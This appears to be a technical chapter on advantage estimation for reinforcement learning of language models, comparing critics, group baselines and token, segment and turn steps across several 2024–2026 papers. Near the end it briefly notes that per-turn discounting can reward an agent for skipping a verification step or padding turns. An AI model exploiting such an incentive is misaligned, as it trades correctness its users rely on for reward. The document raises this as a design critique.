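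A critic is usually about as large as the policy, and because it is trained, it needs memory for gradients and optimiser states as well as weights. Standard RLHF also uses a reward model and a reference model. If an automatic check replaces the reward model and there is no drift penalty to require a reference model, only the policy and critic remain, so dropping the critic roughly halves the memory for weights. Dropping it also removes its initialisation, loss and separate learning rate, each of which can go wrong.

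A group baseline needs several responses per prompt. If a batch has 512 responses, groups of 16 cover only 32 prompts, while a critic allows 512. Smaller groups cover more prompts but give a noisier baseline. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* raises this trade-off as an objection to group methods in general.

The group's advantages also can't be computed until its slowest response finishes. If 5% of responses run to the length limit, a group of four contains at least one of them 19% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. This hardly matters in a synchronous run, because the whole batch waits anyway. An asynchronous run trains on responses as they arrive, so the policy keeps updating while finished responses wait for the rest of their group. By the time it trains on them, it differs more from the version that generated them.

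Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off using automatic rewards given only at the end of each episode. Their critics had access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or grading tests, so they were stronger than the critics in most RLHF runs. On Pendulum, a simple simulated control task, GRPO without the division beat heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size tested when episodes lasted five actions. It needed batches of 256 episodes to do so with 25 actions, and 65,536 episodes with 200 actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead with 200 actions and batches of 65,536 episodes.

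They found the same dependence on batch size when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to work in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. They trained only once per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

| Comparison on terminal tasks | Estimated computation |
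|---|---|
| PPO with 128 attempts per update | 91 GPU-hours |
| GRPO with 512 attempts per update, similar accuracy | 342 GPU-hours |
| GRPO with 2,048 attempts per update, compared with PPO at the same batch size and similar accuracy | 18% to 29% less than PPO |

One score for the whole response was enough when the team could afford a great many responses per update, and it was also cheaper in that case. With fewer responses per update, the critic saved more than it cost. These estimates leave out the cost of the processors that run the terminals, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Including that cost would preserve PPO's advantage at small batches and shrink GRPO's percentage saving at large ones.

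## Should one step be a token, a passage or a turn?

Gamma and lambda act once per step, so their effect depends on what counts as a step. Up to now a step has been one token, but an agent that uses tools works in turns, where a turn is everything the model writes before a tool or a user replies. Suppose an agent has another 2,000 tokens to write, spread evenly over 20 turns. With a lambda of 0.95 per token, the current token receives about $3 \times 10^{-45}$ of the final score directly. With 0.95 per turn, the current turn receives $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. A per-token lambda would have to be $0.95^{1/100}$, about 0.9995, to give the same decay. Gamma converts in the same way.

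### What a longer step changes

Two estimators with the same overall decay can still differ, because longer steps use fewer of the critic's predictions. When a step covers several tokens, the tokens' TD residuals add up to one residual for the step, and the predictions inside the step cancel. With gamma at 1 and a single score at the end, a step's residual is the prediction at the start of the next step minus the prediction at its own start. All tokens in the step share one advantage.

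Here is the four-token response from earlier, which scores 1, with steps of one and two tokens.

| Token | Prediction before it | One-token steps, λ = 0 | Two-token steps, λ = 0 | One-token steps, λ = 0.95 | Two-token steps, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.442 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.361 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.6 |

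With two-token steps, the predictions of 0.6 and 0.8 have no effect. This removes an error if they were wrong but loses information if they were right, because at lambda 0 the first token now shares the penalty for the second.

When lambda is 1, the step size affects only the baseline. Each token's advantage is the score minus the critic's prediction at the start of its step, instead of the prediction for the token's own prefix. Neither baseline biases the gradient. If one step covers the whole response, the baseline for every token is the critic's prediction for the prompt. RLOO and GRPO do something close to this, but use a group average instead of a critic.

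### Groups of a few tokens

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested longer steps in RLHF with reward models fitted to human preferences. The policy still writes one token at a time, but the program then divides the response into groups of tokens, adds up the rewards in each group and estimates one advantage per group. PPO's clipping also applies to the probability of the whole group.

By default, all groups have the same number of tokens. Chai and colleagues also tried lengths chosen at random from 2, 3, 5 and 10 tokens, grammatical phrases of at most five tokens, and groups that end when adding the next token would make the group less predictable on average.

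In tests on Gemma models, GPT-4 preferred the grouped version's summaries to ordinary PPO's 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 86% with 7 billion. Human judges preferred them 74% and 69% of the time. The gain in chat was less certain. GPT-4 preferred the grouped version 58% and 72% of the time, but human judges only 52% and 56%. Each comparison used 50 prompts, so the standard error is about 7 points and the human results for chat are compatible with no difference.

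The paper also reports gains in reward-model score as percentages, which mean little because these scores have no natural zero. On summaries, the smaller model's score rose from 0.84 to 1.41, a 68% gain. Adding 5 to every score would make the same improvement a 10% gain. Training speed is a better measure. The smaller model needed about 1,700 updates to reach the score that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. In a separate test that used a compiler-based reward instead of a preference model, the share of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

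Chai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller number of decisions, which they say reduces the variance of the gradient. But their formula multiplies every token's gradient by the score of the whole response. Grouping the tokens doesn't change the result, because the log-probability of a group is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. So the improvement must come from the advantages or the clipping.

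A simpler explanation is that grouping tokens raises the effective lambda. In a 50-token summary with lambda at 0.95, the first token gets 8% of the score directly. With five-token steps, the first step gets 63%. A per-token lambda of about 0.99 would have nearly the same effect, and Ahmadian and colleagues had found that higher lambdas gave higher rewards on short chat answers. The other results fit this explanation. Every group length tested beat single tokens, and treating the whole summary as one step gave the highest reward-model score. Fixed and random lengths also scored higher than grammatical phrases, so the distance between boundaries seems to have mattered more than their position. GPT-4, however, rated five-token groups best overall.

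### Boundaries at unexpected tokens

Position may matter more in long reasoning. Segmental Advantage Estimation (SAE), which Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, developed at Tencent, starts a new segment at every token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.2. Such tokens often mark the start of a new idea, while the tokens between them mostly complete a phrase or a calculation. The recursion is the same as in GAE, except that lambda applies only at the boundaries:

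$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if token } t+1 \text{ starts a new segment} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the third token in the four-token example is unexpected, SAE's advantages at a lambda of 0.95 are 0.47, 0.37, 0.6 and 0.2. They differ from the advantages for two-token steps only in the baseline, because SAE still subtracts the critic's prediction for each token's own prefix.

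Ignoring the critic at predictable tokens makes sense because the value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the value after it can differ from the value before it by at most 1% of the range of scores. If the critic's two predictions differ by more than that, at least one of them must be wrong.

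Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long and were checked automatically. All the PPO versions used a pretrained critic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before it became unstable | 35.4 | 27.5 | 74.1 | 15.3 | 38.1 |
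| PPO, λ = 1 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 74.9 | 16.3 | 38.8 |
| PPO, length rule with α = 0.2 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 78.4 | 16.3 | 38.9 |
| SAE | 38.5 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 17.6 | 41.0 |

SAE also did better than GRPO and PPO (lambda = 1) on models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science questions. The exact threshold hardly mattered, since SAE beat the baselines on the smallest model with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.9.

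To check the advantage estimates directly, Gong and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from the start and end of each passage and used the change in average score as a reference. SAE's advantages correlated with this reference more closely than GAE's did at any lambda they tried. The reference gives every token in a passage the same value, which may favour SAE because it is also built from passages.

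Gong and colleagues also derive a limit on the bias, for segments of equal length $M$. They assume that the critic's error at position $t$ of a $T$-token response is at most $c\,e^{(T-t)/b}$, so it may be larger the more text remains. The bias at the first token is then at most

$$c\,e^{T/b}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/b}-\lambda}\right].$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the baseline's error, which cancels in the gradient, so only the fraction matters. If $b$ is 1,000 and lambda is 0.95, the fraction is 0.98 for single tokens and 0.71 for 20-token segments. But single tokens with a lambda of $0.95^{1/20}$, or about 0.9974, give 0.72. Under these assumptions, using equal segments is almost the same as raising lambda. This agrees with a preliminary experiment in which equal segments didn't make training more efficient. Fixed groups may have helped in *MA-RLHF* because they let the reward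 affect advantages at earlier tokens, which the PPO baselines here already did with lambdas at or close to 1.

In SAE, a boundary depends on which token the policy picks, which can bias the estimate even if the critic is exact. Suppose the policy picks a routine token 90% of the time, raising the chance of passing by 0.05, and a rare token 10% of the time, lowering it by 0.45. These changes average to zero. If only the rare token's change is multiplied by a lambda of 0.95, the average becomes about 0.002. This bias is small compared with the errors of a real critic.

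### Skipping over tool output

When an agent runs a program or a search, the result becomes part of the prefix, although the policy didn't write it. The result's tokens get no policy update, but the recursion still has to carry later residuals back across them. If each token counts as a step, a 300-token result multiplies those residuals by $0.95^{300}$, or about 0.0000002, before they reach the request.

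*Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization* (SAO), the method that Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this with skip-observation GAE. It links the last token of one turn, $u$, directly to the first token of the next, $v$:

$$\delta_u = r_u + \gamma V(s_v) - V(s_u), \qquad \hat{A}_u = \delta_u + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_v.$$

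The prefix $s_v$ includes the tool's output. Within a turn, the usual formulas apply.

Suppose the policy writes two tokens to call a program, receives 300 tokens of output and writes a two-token answer that scores 1. The critic's prediction stays at 0.5 while the program prints, then rises to 0.8 at the last token of output, when the result appears. Gamma is 1 and lambda is 0.95.

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, skipping the output | Advantage, counting each output token as a step |
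|---|---|---|---|
| Call, first token | 0.4 | 0.561 | 0.1 |
| Call, second token | 0.5 | 0.485 | Practically 0 |
| Answer, first token | 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Answer, second token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the skipping version credits the call for the useful result, but it also credits the call for luck, because the prediction for $s_v$ depends on what the tool returned. The residual therefore still contains the randomness of the environment, although Hou and colleagues write that their formula filters it out. If a search is equally likely to raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 or to lower it to 0.2, even an exact critic gives the same query a residual of either 0.3 or −0.3. Only an average over many searches shows that the query made no difference.

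### Training SAO

SAO is designed for asynchronous training. It samples one response per prompt so that no response waits for the rest of a group. This means it needs a good critic to replace the group average. Hou and colleagues pretrained the critic on a lot of data. During reinforcement learning, they updated it twice for each policy update, using full returns as targets, and froze its attention layers because training them produced very large gradients. For the policy, they set lambda by the length rule with an $\alpha$ of 1.5, so about half the final score reached the first token directly.

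They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, to solve mathematics problems with Python. An automatic check provided the reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Critic's attention layers trained too | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| *VAPO* | 91.3 | 69.0 |
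| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| No critic; average of the prompt's last 8 scores as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

A separately trained version solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 27.0% for GRPO. Z.AI used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. None of the runs in the table tests the effect of skipping the tool output, and the differences between them mainly show how much SAO depends on its critic.

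### Starting without a pretrained critic

The pretrained critic behind SAO isn't public. Bai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com reproduced the method without one in *Li²SAO* (2026) and called the result LiSAO. Their critic started as a copy of the 4-billion-parameter policy with a new output layer, and they trained it alone for only ten steps before they began updating the policy. They compared LiSAO with GRPO on mathematics, once with plain text solutions and once with Python, using automatic checks both times.

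On plain mathematics, GRPO led LiSAO by 9.9 points after 100 training steps, 11.1 after 200 and 1.7 after 500, averaged over three years of AIME problems. With Python, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but LiSAO was 1.4 points ahead after 500. LiSAO's lead was measured on 90 problems, and another training run could easily reverse it.

Bai and colleagues blame the slow start on a "cold" critic that can't yet predict returns. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on plain mathematics and −5 with Python. It reached zero, the level of a constant baseline, only at about step 30 on plain mathematics and step 36 with Python.

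This diagnosis fits the Python runs, where LiSAO trailed from the start and caught up as the critic improved. It fits the plain mathematics runs less well, because LiSAO fell behind there after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a single solution has little structure for a critic to use, but that would explain a tie better than an 11-point deficit. A group of eight responses immediately shows how hard a prompt is, whereas a critic with slightly positive explained variance may still be a much worse baseline. The two methods also used different clipping rules.

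Their remedy, Li²SAO, starts with groups of eight responses and updates the policy with GRPO's advantages. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each response's score minus the group average, so it can't succeed just by recognising hard prompts. A second loss term trains it to rate successful responses above failed ones. Training switches to one response per prompt and skip-observation GAE once the critic's explained variance on these relative scores exceeds 0.2 and it ranks more than 65% of success-failure pairs correctly, both for the same ten steps in a row. The switch can't happen before step 60 and happens by step 150 at the latest. In these runs it came at step 142 for plain mathematics and step 137 with Python.

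| Method | Plain mathematics, step 100 | Plain mathematics, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

Li²SAO was also faster on the same eight GPUs. On plain mathematics it took 28.9 hours, compared with 36.4 for GRPO under the better of two ways of dividing the GPUs. In software engineering, the three methods ranked in the same order as with Python, but the gaps were small. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training with Li²SAO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 24.6% with GRPO. The test has 500 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

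The test for switching could be stricter. Both conditions use the critic's prediction at the last token, when the answer is almost complete, so a critic could pass without being able to judge early prefixes. After the switch, the critic also has to learn how hard each prompt is, because its earlier targets left that out. The training curves show no collapse at the switch, perhaps because an $\alpha$ of 1.5 limits how much the early advantages depend on the critic.

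### One advantage per turn

Hou and colleagues found that, with tools, treating a whole turn as one step did worse than treating each token as one. A turn seems a natural choice because the environment responds only to complete turns, and an agent takes far fewer turns than tokens. After 400 training steps, SAO with token-level estimates scored 89.8% on AIME 2025. A turn-level version that averaged the critic's predictions within each turn scored 85.8%, and one that used the prediction at the turn's last token scored 87.3%. The length rule counted turns in both of these versions, so the first turn still received about half the score directly.

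However, both versions use a baseline that depends on the turn being evaluated, which a baseline must not do. A prediction at the end of a turn already reflects what the turn contains. Suppose a good query raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. At lambda 1, the turn's advantage should be the score minus 0.5, or 0.3 on average. If we instead subtract the prediction made after the query, the average is 0, and training does not make the good query more likely. Averaging the predictions within a turn causes a milder form of the same problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using turns as steps.

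*Turn-PPO* (2025) takes the value from the last token before the model's response, where it is a valid baseline. The next two studies do the same, and both compare using a turn as the step with using a token.

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a search agent's critic changed its predictions mainly between turns. In a typical episode, differences between the turns' average predictions made up 89.5% of the variance. Ren and colleagues therefore compute GAE over turns and then adjust it for each token:

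$$\hat{A}_{t,i} = \hat{A}_t^{\text{turn}} + w\,\big(\hat{A}_{t,i}^{\text{local}} - \text{average of } \hat{A}_t^{\text{local}} \text{ over the turn}\big).$$

Here $\hat{A}_{t,i}^{\text{local}}$ is a token-level GAE estimate for token $i$ that stops at the end of turn $t$, and $w$ is the strength of the adjustment. Subtracting the average lets the adjustment redistribute credit within a turn without changing the turn's average advantage. Lambda is 0.8 per turn and 0.95 per token, which gives effective ranges of 5 turns and 20 tokens.

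They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search for information, with one task reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates in per cent on three benchmarks.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with token-level GAE | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 35.6 | 8.2 |
| Turn-level advantage only ($w = 0$) | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Turn-level advantage with token adjustment ($w = 1$) | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |
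| The same, with token-level probability ratios | 45.7 | 36.4 | 8.9 |

Turn-level advantages without the token adjustment beat token-level PPO by 0.7 to 2.5 points, the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found. But this version also based PPO's probability ratio on whole turns, and that change alone added 1.0 to 3.1 points in the full method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that turn-level advantages are better by themselves. The gain from the token adjustment is larger and clearer, because the method in the last row of the table uses ordinary token-level ratios and still beats PPO and SAO. Each setting had only one training run.

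Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same formula in *VETTA*, with separate critic outputs for turns and tokens. Their rewards came from simulated environments. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with a reward only for success, token-level GAE that skips observations solved 35.4% of puzzles, Turn-PPO solved 78.1% and the combination solved 84.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best single-level method used turns on household tasks and tokens on a simulated shopping site, and the combination beat it in both cases.

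In another test on the shopping site, whether turns or tokens worked better depended on how the critic was trained. The table gives the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Advantage used for the policy | Critic trained on turn and token values | Critic trained only on the values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn-level | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Turn-level plus centred token-level | 72.8% | – |

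Adding the two kinds of advantage without subtracting the token-level average gave only 55.0%. A critic with just the first two of the original model's 28 layers worked better than one with all 28, and it cut the time spent on the critic by about 90%.

### Discounting by turn

Chen and colleagues also discount by turn, setting gamma and lambda to 0.95 per turn and 1 per token. A plan therefore loses value if it takes more turns, but not if its responses are longer. Discounted back to the first turn, a success after 5 turns is worth $0.95^4$, or 0.81, and a success after 10 turns is worth 0.63. A plan that succeeds 80% of the time in 5 turns therefore ranks slightly above one that always succeeds in 10.

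Discounting by turn may suit an agent whose tool calls are slow or expensive, but it also rewards the agent for skipping a check that would have caught a mistake. A turn of 50 tokens adds the same discount as one of 5,000, so the policy can avoid the discount by writing more in each turn.

The main experiments in *VETTA* don't isolate the effect of this discount. Ren and colleagues kept gamma at 1 and varied only the turn-level lambda. Success on BrowseComp-Plus was 47.5% at 0.6, 48.1% at 0.8 and 46.4% at 0.85. They conclude that an intermediate value is best, but the differences are small for single runs, and they didn't try a turn-level lambda of 1.
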